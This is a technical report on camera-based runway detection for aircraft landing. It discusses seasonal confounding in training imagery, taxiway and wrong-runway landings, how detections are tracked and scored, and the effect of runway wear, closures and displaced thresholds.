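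*Exploiting Structure-from-Motion for Robust Vision-Based Map Matching for Aircraft Surface Movement* (2026) describes a related method meant for aircraft on the ground. The method combines several camera pictures into a three-dimensional model, extracts the ground, redraws it as seen from above and aligns the result with a satellite image. The test used iPhone pictures of a stadium, so it does not yet show whether the method works at airports, or across different regions and seasons.

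Software for emergency landings looks for a large, level area free of obstacles instead of a runway. It first sorts the ground into classes such as field, forest, water and buildings. A change of region or season can turn the right choice into the wrong one. A frozen lake under snow looks like a smooth field, and a crop that was ankle-high in spring may be two metres tall by August. A landing system could refuse to work away from a known runway, but an aircraft without power has to come down somewhere, so emergency software must give its best answer even on unfamiliar ground.

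### One season for each place

The Swedish experiment that moved simulated approaches from Lisbon to Doha and Paris is the closest runway experiment to a regional test, but it changed the landscape and the airport together. No published test seems to measure how region affects a runway detector when the runway stays the same, or how season affects one at the same airport.

Satellite-based training pictures are poorly suited to studying the effects of season. A virtual globe such as Google Earth normally shows each place as it looked when a satellite or aircraft photographed it. If the trees around a runway were in leaf then, they will be in leaf in every approach rendered from that imagery. Bougacha and colleagues' scenario files include a date and time, but changing the date doesn't change the season in the underlying photograph. Their three globe sources may show the same airport in different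 seasons, though each source also has its own colours and distortions.

Season and location are therefore confounded, so their effects can't be separated using the data. Suppose that a network's error is 2 pixels at airport A, photographed in summer, and 6 pixels at airport B, photographed in winter. The 4-pixel difference could come from the airport, the season, or both. If the error were also measured as 5 pixels at A in winter and 3 pixels at B in summer, it would show that winter adds 3 pixels at either airport and that B adds 1 pixel in either season.

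A flight simulator that models seasons can supply the missing pictures. An engineer would render the same aircraft positions at every airport in every season, keep the sun and weather fixed, and compare the errors. The comparison would show whether winter increases errors more at some airports than at others, which a regulator would need to know before accepting one seasonal limit for all of them. Bougacha and colleagues needed 15 to 40 hours to render their full set of scenarios in each source, so four seasons would take 60 to 160 hours, or less than a week.

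They list seasonal appearance as future work, along with clouds, weather and night. As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published the seasonal work. Any results will need checking against real pictures, because a simulator might represent autumn only by tinting the trees. The X-Plane detector's poor scores on other sources also suggest that an effect measured in one simulator may not appear elsewhere.

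Fixed cameras could provide that check. *Beyond Clear Skies* (2026), a paper on detecting small drones, includes summer and winter recordings from cameras that stayed in the same positions, so the recordings differ mainly in whether the trees have dense foliage or bare branches. A camera on a hill or mast near an approach path could film a runway in the same way for a year. It would have a single viewpoint, unlike an aircraft, but a change of airport could not explain any seasonal change in the network's errors.

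## Taxiways, roads and parallel runways mistaken for the landing runway

A landing system can detect a strip of pavement, measure it accurately and still guide the aircraft to the wrong place. Pilots make the same mistake, and investigators have recorded in detail what some of them saw. The FAA uses the term "wrong-surface event" for landings and takeoffs on a taxiway, on the wrong runway or at the wrong airport.

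### What three crews saw

Shortly before midnight on 7 July 2017, an Air Canada Airbus A320 was approaching San Francisco, cleared to land on 28R, the right-hand runway of a parallel pair. The left-hand runway, 28L, was closed and dark. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the pilots did not remember the closure and expected to see two lit runways, with theirs on the right. KQED's *NTSB Faults Air Canada Pilots for Last Year's Near Disaster at SFO* reports that they mistook the only lit runway, 28R, for 28L. They lined up with the lit strip to its right, Taxiway C, where four airliners were waiting to take off.

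The crew saw lights across the supposed runway and asked whether they were cleared to land. The controller correctly replied that nobody else was on 28R. The pilots applied power only after passing over the first airliner at 100 feet, and the A320 got as low as 60 feet above the second. They could have used the runway's ILS as a backup, but the first officer had missed the step of entering its frequency by hand, which no other approach in the airline's A320 database required. A Boeing 737 crew who landed four minutes earlier also thought the taxiway looked like a runway, but lateral guidance from their instruments helped them avoid the mistake.

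Delta flight 60 landed on a taxiway at Atlanta before dawn on 19 October 2009. One of its three pilots was ill, and late in the approach the crew accepted a change from runway 27L to the parallel 27R. The captain then lined up on "the next brightest set of lights", according to *Safety Recommendation* (2011), a letter from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American accident investigator. The lights belonged to Taxiway M, which was 61 metres north of the runway and empty at the time.

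The approach lights and ILS for 27R were off. The runway's edge lights were at their lowest setting, which was correct for a clear night, while the taxiway's were at their highest. *Blue Edge Lights* (Rosenkrans, 2011) describes four approaches that investigators later flew with the same settings. From the air, the taxiway's signs looked white, like runway edge lights, and its centreline lights stood out more than the runway's. Observers could not recognise the taxiway's edge lights as blue until about 500 feet, some 40 seconds before touchdown.

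The captain was also following the runway's PAPI, the row of lights that shows the glide path. It stood to the right of the runway, between the runway and the taxiway, so an aircraft lined up with the taxiway would have had it on the left, where pilots usually expect it.

In January 2014 a Southwest Airlines Boeing 737 bound for Branson, Missouri, landed at a smaller airport a few miles away. The pilots told investigators they saw the smaller airport's beacon and runway lights first and mistook them for Branson's. Its runway pointed about 20 degrees away from the intended one and was roughly half as long.

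The first two crews made their mistakes at airports they knew. The Air Canada captain had flown to San Francisco "lots of times" and had never seen 28L dark, which strengthened the expectation of two lit runways. The Delta captain had been based at Atlanta for five years and the first officer for eight.

### How often it happens and what the alerts do

The FAA counted 596 wrong-surface landings and approaches in fiscal years 2016 to 2018, or about four a week (NBAA, 2018). General aviation, which excludes scheduled airlines and the military, accounted for 86% of them. A later study by a joint government and industry group, GAJSC's *Incorrect Surfaces Study*, puts the share at 83%. In an undated article, NBAA reports that wrong-surface incidents occur about once a day in the United States. That figure may include takeoffs, so it doesn't show that wrong-surface landings have become more common.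 SKYbrary's *Wrong-Surface Events* (2025) notes that the FAA, EASA and the airline association IATA have all warned of a rising trend since 2017.

More recent figures are available for runway incursions, which only partly overlap with landings on the wrong surface. AVweb's *Severe Runway Incursions Jump 44% in 2025* reports more than 1,600 incursions in the United States that year. The FAA defines an incursion as the incorrect presence of an aircraft, vehicle or person in a runway's protected area. This includes landing on the wrong runway but, read literally, not landing on a taxiway.

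In 2009, the Atlanta tower had ASDE-X, a surveillance system that uses radar and other sensors to track aircraft on and near the ground. It could warn controllers about an aircraft landing on a closed runway, but not about one landing on a taxiway. The controller checked the display, saw no alert and took that to mean all was well.

The manufacturer told the NTSB that new software might give controllers up to 15 seconds' warning before touchdown. An aircraft descending at three degrees and 140 knots is about 185 feet up 15 seconds before touchdown. Air Canada 759 passed that height roughly ten seconds before its crew applied power, so a similar alert at San Francisco could have helped a little.

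After the San Francisco incident, the NTSB asked for alerts in the tower and the cockpit. The FAA has since added taxiway-landing prediction to ASDE-X and introduced Approach Runway Verification, which warns controllers when an aircraft is lined up with the wrong surface or airport. Some cockpits also have alerts based on satellite position.

No public before-and-after comparison seems to show how many wrong-surface landings these tools have prevented. Counting alerts would overstate the tools' effect, because some crews would have gone around anyway. A better measure would compare how many misaligned aircraft descended below 200 feet at the same airports before and after installation.

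### Detection, tracking and selection

The Florida prototype's detector was wrong when it marked a river with two bridges as a runway. But on the two failed approaches to Vero Beach's runway 12L, it correctly detected the parallel runway, which came into view first. The problem there was in choosing which runway to follow.

Between detection and selection comes the tracker. In the design that Balduzzi and colleagues describe, it offers a box for selection only after the detector has found it in enough consecutive pictures. This removes most random errors. If a false box appears in a picture with probability *p*, at a random position, the chance that *n* in a row fall within the same small region is at most

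$$P \le (A\,p)^{n}$$

where *A* is the share of the picture that the region covers. With *p* = 0.1, *A* = 0.01 and *n* = 5, the limit is one in a thousand trillion.

But unlike a random error, a river stays in one place on the ground, so the tracker can follow it as easily as a runway. If the detector marked the river in 90% of pictures, there would be a 59% chance of it marking the river in all five of any five consecutive pictures. Balduzzi and colleagues say that the false detections in their flights were systematic in this way. They blame a lack of training data and a confidence cutoff chosen to avoid missing runways.

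The tracker may also have given an advantage to whichever runway appeared first, because a runway that came into view later would also have become available for selection later. If a track needs five consecutive detections and the detector misses the runway in 5% of pictures, the average wait is about 5.8 pictures, or just under a second at six pictures a second. At the prototype's slower detection rate, the same rule would have taken about eight seconds.

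The design leaves the choice between parallel runways to a pilot or another system. On the failed approaches to 12L, the prototype never established a track on the intended runway and withheld guidance because its uncertainty was high. The main text reports two such approaches, but the chart captions in the appendix describe only one.

Balduzzi and colleagues planned for a later version to show the pilot every detected runway and have the pilot select the right one. Their hazard analysis, which assumes daylight and good visibility, rates a false detection as a minor failure in this arrangement because the crew can see that the displayed picture does not match the runway.

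Pilots' own mistakes cast doubt on that reasoning. According to FAA figures quoted by Flight Safety Australia, 89% of wrong-surface events happened in daylight. For example, the NTSB reported that Delta flight 2196 lined up with a taxiway at Atlanta at about 11 a.m. in November 2017 before going around. A pilot who has already mistaken a taxiway for the runway might well confirm a box drawn around it. Pilots should be much better at rejecting a box around a river than one around a parallel taxiway.

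### Why finding every runway is not enough

A controller normally gives a landing clearance by radio, so the camera image doesn't show which runway the aircraft may use. A detector could find every runway at an airport and still provide no way to choose between two parallel ones.

The painted runway number could confirm the choice of runway, but it usually becomes legible too late. American runway numbers are about 18 metres tall, but on a typical three-degree approach the number is only about one pixel tall in a LARD 2.0 image taken a kilometre before the threshold. It reaches ten pixels about 200 metres out, after guidance in that dataset's operational design domain has ended. A longer lens could make it legible sooner.

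Choosing a runway by its position in the image is also risky. Suppose the software is set to expect two parallel runways and picks the right-hand of the two it detects. If the detector missed the unlit runway 28L at San Francisco and marked Taxiway C as a runway, this rule would select the taxiway, as the pilots did. Matching each detection to a map position avoids this problem, as long as the aircraft's position is known accurately enough.

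The stored runway width offers another check. A system that measures a narrow taxiway but uses the width of the intended runway will overestimate the aircraft's height by the ratio of the two widths, and comparing the estimate with an altimeter can reveal the error.

| Intended runway and stored width | Surface the camera has found | Calculated height when the true height is 100 m |
|---|---|---|
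| San Francisco 28R, 61 m | Taxiway C, 23 m | 267 m |
| Atlanta 27R, 46 m | Taxiway M, 23 m | 200 m |
| Vero Beach 12R, 32 m | Runway 12L, 23 m | 139 m |
| Any runway | A parallel runway of the same width | 100 m |

The check would work well against both taxiways, but it would not catch a parallel runway of equal width. It also requires the network to mark the taxiway's real edges. At night, a network might instead mark rows of lights or signs that are farther apart than the edges.

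### How LARD 2.0 handles several runways

Bougacha and colleagues extended LARD to larger airports partly because airports with two or more runways handle 80% of commercial air traffic. For each camera position, their software lists every runway that could be in view and checks whether the aircraft is inside that runway's approach cone. If every value is within its limit, the runway is labeled "In ODD". If any value exceeds its limit but none is more than twice its limit, the runway is labeled "Extended ODD". A detector is not expected to find a runway if any value is more than twice its limit.

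The label for a parallel runway can therefore change during one approach. Suppose an aircraft is flying down the centreline of one runway, with a second runway 200 metres to the side and the two thresholds level. The sideways limit is three degrees, so beyond about 3.8 kilometres the aircraft is inside both cones and both runways count as In ODD. Between 3.8 and 1.9 kilometres, the second runway is Extended ODD. Closer in, it has neither label, although it may still be plainly visible.

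These labels record where the aircraft is, but not which runway it was cleared to use. At five kilometres, a detector gets a full score for finding both runways and would lose points for reporting only the cleared one.

Because ordinary mAP penalises a detector for finding a runway just outside the limits, Bougacha and colleagues define an extended score:

$$\text{e-mAP} = \max_{J \subseteq E}\ \text{mAP}(I \cup J)$$

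Here *I* is the set of runways within the ODD and *E* is the set of Extended ODD runways. The formula uses the subset *J* of *E* that gives the detector its best score, so finding a borderline runway can raise the score but missing one doesn't lower it.

The table gives mAP50 scores for their two detectors, which differed only in the runways labelled for training.

| Runways that count as correct | Trained on In ODD only | Trained on both kinds |
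|---|---|---|
| In ODD only | 0.967 | 0.870 |
| Both kinds | 0.908 | 0.967 |
| Extended score | 0.965 | 0.969 |

The first detector found about 57% of the 8,178 Extended ODD runways, although it was never trained on them as targets. The second found about 95%. The two detectors have nearly the same extended score, so that score is useful for comparing detectors but less useful for checking whether a detector stays within its ODD.

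The published figures don't quite fit the formula. Choosing no extended runways would give the ordinary In ODD score, so the extended score should never be lower, but the first detector's score falls from 0.967 to 0.965. The software may have counted every extended runway the detector found instead of searching for the best subset.

The same results show how little is known about false detections. The first detector produced 80,002 boxes, but at most 58,242 could match a labelled runway, so at least 21,760 (27%) were surplus. For the second detector, the share was at least 39%. Its high mAP50 when both kinds of runway are counted implies that most of its surplus boxes had low confidence, so a stricter cutoff would remove many of them. Some were probably duplicates or real runways outside the extended limits. Others may have been taxiways or roads, but Bougacha and colleagues do not break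 them down by type.

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to report how often a runway detector mistakes taxiways or highways for runways. A regulator would need that rate, because confidently identifying a taxiway as a runway is far more dangerous than detecting the correct runway twice.

### Whether people and networks confuse the same things

The limited evidence suggests that people and networks make some of the same mistakes for different reasons. The crews at San Francisco and Atlanta were tired and had incomplete information about the runway they were looking for. A network does not get tired or misremember a closure notice, but the prototype mistook a river for a runway. Few pilots would do that in daylight, because they would also notice the banks, the water and the lack of an airport.

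Parallel surfaces cause trouble for both. The FAA figures in Flight Safety Australia say that about 75% of wrong-surface incidents involve parallel runways. This does not establish that airports with parallel runways have a higher rate of such incidents, because many landings take place there. If a share *s* of all landings is at these airports, and the 75% figure means that three-quarters of the incidents happened there, their rate relative to other airports is

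$$\frac{0.75/s}{0.25/(1-s)} = \frac{3(1-s)}{s}$$

The rate would be three times as high as at other airports if half of all landings were at such airports, but no higher if the share were three-quarters. The FAA could settle this by publishing incidents per landing for each type of layout.

The evidence that layout affects mistakes is better for mistakes on the ground. Healey, Debban and colleagues (2026), in *Runway Incursion Mitigation Fiscal Year 2025 Annual Summary Report*, cite an earlier study that linked nonstandard taxiway geometry to more incursions. The FAA has since made changes at 112 sites, and AIN's *FAA Program Data Shows Runway Incursions Down 77% Where Geometry Was Fixed* (2026) reports that yearly incursions there fell by 77%. Part of the fall may have happened anyway, since sites chosen after several bad years tend to have better ones later. The figures are also little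 evidence of what a pilot or a camera sees from three kilometres away.

The layout that matters from the air extends beyond the airport fence. One of the wrong-airport landings that Schubert and colleagues cite involved a Boeing 747 in Wichita, Kansas, where several airports have roughly north-south runways. A written description that records only the number of parallel runways would leave out a similar runway at a neighboring airport, or a straight road or canal under the approach.

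An applicant could search maps for such look-alikes before flying. For each runway, software would list every long, straight strip nearby that points within about 20 degrees of the runway's direction. Bougacha and colleagues' image generator accepts any list of camera positions, so an engineer could render approaches to each taxiway, road or canal on the list and count how often the detector marks it as a runway with high confidence. The test should include pictures with and without the real runway in view. Having pilots judge the same pictures would show whether they and the network confuse the same strips.

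## Wear, resurfacing, closures and displaced thresholds at a known airport

An airport can change after a regulator has approved it. Paint wears off, tyres blacken the touchdown zone, and contractors lay new asphalt or close part of a runway for the night. Each change makes a listed runway less like the one the applicant tested. The other two approaches to approval have a similar weakness. A worn runway may no longer fit its written description, and a moved threshold makes the airport database wrong.

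### How pavement ages

Asphalt and concrete differ most in brightness when they are new. Fresh asphalt is nearly black because bitumen coats every stone. Over several years, sun and traffic wear the coating away and the surface turns grey. Fresh concrete is pale and darkens as dirt and algae collect on it. The table applies the earlier contrast formula to assumed round figures for each surface.

| Surface and assumed reflectance | Contrast with green grass (8%) | Contrast with dry grass (22%) | Contrast of fresh white paint (70%) with the surface |
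|---|---|---|---|
| New asphalt, 5% | −0.23 | −0.63 | 0.87 |
| Worn asphalt, 12% | 0.20 | −0.29 | 0.71 |
| New concrete, 35% | 0.63 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Old concrete, 25% | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.47 |

New asphalt can make a runway that was slightly brighter than green grass darker than the grass. Old concrete is almost indistinguishable from dry grass around it, although its paint stands out better than when the concrete was new.

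Resurfacing a busy runway usually takes many nights, because the runway has to reopen each morning. Until the work is finished, dark new asphalt may meet grey old asphalt in a straight line across the full width of the runway. A network could misidentify that line as a threshold, and the line moves as the work advances. A large rectangular patch could have a similar effect.

Grooves matter less because the camera can't see individual grooves from a kilometre away, where one pixel of a LARD 2.0 picture covers more than a metre. The FAA's standard grooves run across the runway, are six millimetres wide and deep, and lie 38 millimetres apart. The agency's guidance on keeping runways from becoming slippery is *Measurement, Construction, and Maintenance of Skid Resistant Airport Pavement Surfaces* (1997), which it lists as active.

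The grooves do help drain water, and standing water can greatly change how a runway looks. Still water reflects about 2% of light from straight above, but about 72% of light arriving at three degrees to the surface. A flooded patch that looks dark in a satellite picture can therefore look as bright as the sky to a camera on an approaching aircraft. Training pictures rendered from satellite imagery will not show this unless the software adds it.

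### Rubber, cleaning and repainting

Landing tyres leave rubber in the touchdown zone, where it can fill the texture of the pavement and make the runway slippery. The FAA suggests how often airports should remove the rubber. The last column is each interval multiplied by the highest number of landings in its row.

| Daily jet landings at one runway end | Suggested interval between removals | Most landings between removals |
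|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 15 | 2 years | About 10,000 |
| 16 to 30 | 1 year | About 11,000 |
| 31 to 90 | 6 months | About 16,000 |
| 91 to 150 | 4 months | About 18,000 |
| 151 to 210 | 3 months | About 19,000 |
| More than 210 | 2 months | No fixed maximum |

If more than a fifth of the landings are by wide-body aircraft, the airport should use the interval for the next busier group.

Rubber makes markings harder to see because it darkens both the paint and the pavement. Suppose white paint reflects 70% of the light, worn asphalt 12% and rubber 5%. Once rubber covers 80% of both surfaces, the paint reflects 18% and the asphalt about 6%, so the difference shrinks from 58 percentage points to about 12.

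The aiming point and touchdown markings get most of the tyre rubber. Threshold stripes stay cleaner because most aircraft are still in the air when they cross them, so a system that uses the threshold corners should lose less accuracy than one that uses the aiming point. But a network may also have learned to recognise a runway partly by the dark smear a few hundred metres in, which cleaning can remove overnight.

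Airports schedule runway cleaning by measuring friction, since the FAA warns that people can't judge it reliably by eye. A runway can therefore pass its friction test while its markings are too dark for a camera to detect.

There is less evidence on repainting. *Evaluation of Alternative Pavement Marking Materials* (Bagot, 1995) reports a year-long test of five materials at Atlantic City, Pittsburgh and Phoenix. It concludes that tougher materials could cut repainting on many parts of an airport from several times a year to once every couple of years. Epoxies lasted well under snowploughs but yellowed in strong sunlight. Paint can also discolour from stains. The New Hampshire transport department's *Airport Pavement Paint Study* (NHDOT, 2020) found that a stain-resistant additive made white markings at Laconia Airport last longer.

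A description that says only "markings in good condition" leaves a lot to judgement. The FAA has been working towards numerical limits for the reflectivity, colour and share of paint remaining of markings in service. To help set these limits, its researchers measured test markings every month from April 2017 to April 2018, recording their colour and how well they reflected light back to its source. One test site was at Newark, where the markings were exposed to heavy traffic, rubber removal and snow clearing. An applicant could use the same limits in an operational design domain.

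### Closed runways and moved thresholds

A displaced threshold lies partway along the pavement, often because of an obstacle under the approach. Aircraft may not land on the pavement before it but can usually take off from there. American airports call it a "relocated threshold" when they also close the pavement before it, for example during runway work. In Australia, "displaced" also covers such temporary changes.

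| Situation | Usual American markings | Likely appearance from three kilometres |
|---|---|---|
| Permanently closed runway | Yellow crosses at both ends and every 305 m; no threshold stripes, number or touchdown markings | An unmarked runway |
| Temporarily closed runway | Yellow crosses or raised lighted crosses at the ends, sometimes nothing; normal markings remain | A normal runway |
| Displaced threshold | White arrows leading to a white bar, with threshold stripes beyond it | A slightly longer runway |
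| Relocated threshold | Often a white bar; the old markings may remain | A normal runway, perhaps with vehicles near one end |

The FAA's *Airport Marking Aids and Signs* specifies yellow markings for closed areas at American airports. ICAO's standard cross for a closed runway is white, so a detector trained only on yellow crosses might miss closures elsewhere. ICAO also lets airports omit the cross during a short closure if controllers warn the crews.

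A painted cross is hard to see from the approach because it lies flat. A cross 18 metres long is about a pixel tall in a LARD 2.0 image taken a kilometre before the threshold. A raised cross five metres high would be about four pixels tall at the same distance, and its lights would make it easier to notice.

Even a conspicuous cross helps only if the crew or the camera system checks the surface it marks. On the night Air Canada 759 lined up with a taxiway at San Francisco, a flashing lighted cross marked the closed runway 28L, but the crew was focused on other pavement.

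Some closures leave no mark at the runway's threshold. On 31 October 2000, Singapore Airlines flight 006 tried to take off from Taipei on the partially closed runway 05R instead of the parallel 05L. The Aviation Safety Council's official report, *Crashed on a Partially Closed Runway during Takeoff* (2002), gives the time as 11:17 p.m. The Boeing 747 hit construction equipment, and 83 of the 179 people aboard died, according to *Runway excursions on take-off* (2025), a report by Australia's accident investigator, the ATSB.

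The crew knew about the closure. Two months earlier, Taiwan's aviation authority had issued a notice that work would close 05R between two taxiways, according to ICAO's *Safety Management Systems (SMS) Course* (2008). Aircraft could still taxi on the rest of the runway, so the airport put no closure markings at the threshold, and ICAO's rules did not require any. *B744, Taipei Taiwan, 2000* adds that the airport intended to turn 05R into a taxiway but had not yet changed the runway lighting at that end. A good runway detector would probably have correctly identified the pavement as a runway without detecting that it was closed.

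When aircraft both taxi and fly from the same pavement, its appearance is a poor guide to whether they may land there. At London Gatwick, the northern runway has long served as a taxiway whenever the main runway is open. The FAA's *Airport Markings* advises against taxiing on a closed runway, partly because the yellow taxiway lines added for this use can confuse pilots. A 2010 edition also had a section on occasionally using a taxiway as a runway. A network that associates yellow lines with taxiways might reject such a strip when aircraft are allowed to land on it.

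### How works fooled crews at Chicago

*What's on Your Runway?* (Rosenkrans, 2012) describes how Chicago O'Hare relocated the threshold of runway 28 for construction in 2009 and tried to make the closed section look closed. On 14 May an MD-80 touched down on that section before its crew saw the barricades and went around.

Removing the old markings had exposed clean concrete that looked like fresh paint from the air. The yellow chevrons on the closed pavement met the standard but were hard to see from a distance. The airport doubled the chevrons' width and added flashing lights at the new threshold. It also ground down the old touchdown area and painted parts of it black to match the surrounding rubber.

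These changes were meant for pilots to see, and a network might respond to the same clean shapes, or to the ground-down surface, in ways that nobody at the airport could predict. Removing paint can also leave a pattern that no longer means anything but still matches the markings in the network's training images.

### A threshold displaced by 300 metres

Suppose that an airport displaces a threshold by 300 metres and the detector marks the start of the pavement instead. The aircraft should descend at three degrees towards an aiming point 300 metres beyond the true threshold. The system measures those 300 metres from the start of the pavement, so it aims at the true threshold itself. Without a flare, the touchdown point is 300 metres short, and the aircraft is lower than intended all along the approach by

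$$\Delta h = 300 \times \tan 3^\circ \approx 15.7\ \text{m}$$

The intended height over the true threshold was also 15.7 metres, so the aircraft would reach it at ground level. If a truck four metres tall is parked 100 metres before the threshold, the correct path clears it by about 17 metres and the wrong one by about 1.2 metres. The wheels hang below the camera, so they could still hit the truck.

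In a LARD 2.0 picture taken three kilometres from the true threshold, the start of the pavement appears only about six pixels below the threshold. A white threshold bar three metres wide would not fill a whole pixel until the aircraft was about 290 metres away. So for most of the approach, the detector would have to rely on the stripes, lights or arrows to tell the threshold from the start of the pavement.

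The training labels partly determine whether a detector makes this mistake. Bougacha and colleagues mark a runway's near corners at the near edge of its threshold stripes, so their labels should exclude the pavement before a displaced threshold. Labels drawn around the whole pavement would teach a network to include it. Bougacha and colleagues do not report a separate score for runways with displaced thresholds.

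An up-to-date airport database could reveal the error. If the pavement is 3,000 metres long and the database lists 2,700 metres from the displaced threshold, the detected runway is about 11% too long. The shape check described earlier detected a smaller difference than this in simulation. But if the database still lists the old threshold, it will match the incorrect detection, and the check will miss the error.

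The PAPI lights provide another check if the airport has moved them to suit the new threshold. A crew on the low path would see three red lights and one white from about 5.4 kilometres before the PAPI, and four red within 1.8 kilometres of it. A PAPI left in its old position would show two red and two white, making the wrong path look correct.

Designs that measure other landmarks have the same weakness. *Falsification of a Vision-based Automatic Landing System* (2023) describes a prototype that finds landmark points on the runway and calculates the camera's pose from their known coordinates. If an airport repaints one of those landmarks elsewhere, its old coordinates are wrong even when the network finds it perfectly.

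### What notices can and can't do

Airports announce such changes through NOTAMs (notices to airmen), short messages about hazards and altered facilities. Larger airports also repeat important changes in a recorded radio broadcast, the automatic terminal information service (ATIS). Crews normally read the notices before a flight and listen to the broadcast before take-off or landing.

In September 2023, Melbourne Airport was shortening runway 34 from 3,657 to 2,089 metres each night for resurfacing. Two airliners taking off 11 days apart used reduced engine power suited to the full length and lifted off beyond the temporary end. They passed seven metres and less than five metres above the works, according to the ATSB's *Flight crews unaware of shortened runway before taking off over Melbourne Airport*.

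Both crews had received the NOTAM and listened to a broadcast that mentioned the shortened runway, but they wrote down only the weather. ATSB investigators wrote that crews saw "a visual image almost identical to that of a normal runway". The six temporary end lights gave little sense of distance, and neither crew recognised the lights around the works as a sign that the runway was shorter.

For an aircraft landing from the other direction, on runway 16, the works displaced the threshold by 1,568 metres. A system that used the old threshold would have aimed for a point inside the worksite.

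The notices worked for most crews. The ATSB found no other overruns during the works, which suggests that up to 30 departing crews a night used the right runway length. But a crew can miss a notice in a long list. During a serious event in Chicago in 2009, more than 70 notices were in force. Rosenkrans reports that the important one was about 56th on the list, while the first concerned an unlit windsock.

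Even when the correct data is stored on board, a crew can select the wrong entry. At Melbourne, the software that both crews used to calculate take-off performance had a correct entry for the shortened runway, but they chose the full-length entry. At Darwin in 2021, two Boeing 737 crews knew about a displaced threshold but thought it was at their end of the runway. They touched down 932 and 1,153 metres along the runway, although the threshold at their end had not moved. A landing system would make the same mistake if someone entered the displacement for the wrong end.

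Software could instead read the notices and block guidance to an altered runway. That would be safer than relying on a tired crew to find the right notice, though a notice can also go missing. In 2001 a system failure affected a closure notice at Denver, and a controller cleared a Boeing 757 to take off from the closed runway. The landing system should therefore also withhold guidance if it can't confirm that its notices are current.

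A spoken warning is a useful backup. Since 2011, American controllers have added the word "shortened" to clearances for such runways, and some pilots have responded by asking which end was closed. After the first Melbourne take-off, the airport asked Australia's air traffic service to use similar wording, but the service declined because the wording was not standard. Travel Weekly reports that the service has since changed its procedures in response to the two incidents. ICAO has adopted orange signs for temporary changes in runway length, but their main purpose is to warn departing crews, and they would be illegible to a camera several kilometres out.

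### How often an airport needs a new check

Nobody appears to have published a test of a learned runway detector on closed, shortened or newly resurfaced runways. Old satellite images might partly fill this gap. Esri, which supplies one of LARD 2.0's image sources, keeps dated versions of its world imagery, and some of them must show runways during works. An engineer could use them to compare a detector's output on the same runway before, during and after a closure.

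The test would need to define the correct output for a closed runway. A closed runway still has the shape of a runway, so a detector that marks it is partly correct. Training the network to reject every runway with a cross would make safety depend on a mark that is about one pixel tall from a kilometre away. It seems better to use the detector to find the pavement and another part of the system to determine whether aircraft may land there.

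Testing after every gradual change would require far too much flying. Suppose a busy runway has three rubber removals and two repaintings a year. If each of these required 25 new nine-minute approaches, the runway would need about 19 flight hours a year. For all 980 runways in LARD 2.0, that comes to about 18,000 hours a year, five times as much flying as the original test campaign.

An applicant can avoid most of this work by testing the extremes. Pictures taken just before and just after a rubber removal would show the runway at its darkest and cleanest, and the regulator could approve the range between them. The applicant may have to wait for a removal at quieter airports, where the cycle can last two years. Routine repainting needs no new test flights if the markings keep their positions and design, though somebody should check that they have.

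Resurfacing is rarer and deserves new test approaches because it can change the brightness of the whole runway. Melbourne's previous resurfacing project was in 2011, about 12 years before the two take-offs. Recordings from ordinary ILS landings could supply much of the new evidence.

Construction work can change a runway's usable length within hours. At Auckland in 2007, a Boeing 777 crew landed while the full runway was temporarily open, then took off after the airport had shortened it again. The crew still believed they had the full length, and the aircraft cleared the work vehicles by about 28 metres. A camera check made on arrival would have been out of date by departure.

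When a runway changes every night, the simplest rule is to suspend the landing system's approval whenever a notice alters the threshold or usable length. Melbourne Airport went further and cancelled its remaining works that required a shortened runway, according to the ATSB's *Preliminary report into Melbourne take-offs past temporary runway end*.

If a new threshold will stay in place for months, the airport can survey it and the database supplier can publish its position. One approach recorded in clear weather would then show whether the detector marks the right place. In a LARD 2.0 picture taken 500 metres from a threshold displaced by 300 metres, the threshold and the start of the pavement are about 110 pixels apart, so an error that was hard to see from three kilometres would be obvious. The applicant would need a separate approach at night, when the detector has to find the threshold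 by its lights.

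## Grass, gravel and unmarked airfields

Many airfields have neither the straight edges nor the standard markings of a resurfaced and repainted runway. The Florida prototype's limits required a hard surface, and LARD 2.0's required threshold stripes, so both exclude typical grass and gravel strips.

### How many fields a pavement rule excludes

The first two rows of the table come from *Airports, Aircraft, and Airmen*, a table of American statistics. The next two use CIA figures republished in IndexMundi's *Airports*. The last row comes from the Auditor General of Canada's *Civil Aviation Infrastructure in the North* (2017) and covers communities where air travel is the only reliable year-round access.

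| Group | With a paved runway | Without one | Share without |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, public, 2006 | about 3,940 | about 1,290 | 25% |
| United States, private, 2006 | about 4,910 | about 9,840 | 67% |
| United States, CIA count, 2013 | 5,054 | 8,459 | 63% |
| Canada, CIA count, 2013 to 2017 | 523 | 944 | 64% |
| Remote northern Canada, 2017 | 7 | 110 | 94% |

The 2006 figures include heliports and seaplane bases. Heliports made up 5,868 of the 19,624 American landing sites in the FAA's *Administrator's Fact Book* (2019). Paved helipads may explain why the 2006 table has about 3,800 more paved sites than the CIA count. A newer federal figure for the paved share is hard to find, and the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Number of U.S. Airports* lists it as unavailable for 2007 and 2008.

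The CIA's *Airports* (2022) counts airfields recognisable from the air, which may include abandoned ones. Its total for Canada is 213 higher than the 1,254 land aerodromes in Transport Canada's *Transportation in Canada 2023*. Even if all 213 extra airfields were unpaved, 58% of the remaining 1,254 would also be unpaved.

In these figures, a farm strip with ten landings a year counts as much as a busy airport. A rule requiring paved runways would therefore exclude far less than 63% of American landings, but it would exclude nearly every airport in remote northern Canada.

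### Who lands there

Many users of these airfields are private flyers. Pilots of vintage tailwheel aircraft, ultralights and gliders often prefer turf, according to EAA (2022), an association of recreational pilots. FAA design guidance now also covers turf areas beside paved runways, and the agency can approve these areas at the airport owner's request, according to the Recreational Aviation Foundation's *FAA Acknowledges Turf Operations After Collaborative Effort*. At such an airport, a detector would probably mark the pavement when the pilot wants to land on the grass next to it.

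Other people have no alternative to such airfields. In northern Ontario, 31 First Nations rely on 29 provincial airports whose gravel runways average 3,500 feet (1,070 metres), according to Nishnawbe Aski Nation (2025), which represents First Nations there. The Alaska Department of Transportation and Public Facilities says that 82% of the state's communities depend on aviation all year and that aircraft often serve as ambulances. Oregon has a class of airport for remote access and emergency services. The State of Oregon's *Davis Field* gives the minimum standard for this class as a turf, dirt or gravel runway 2,500 feet long and 60 feet wide.

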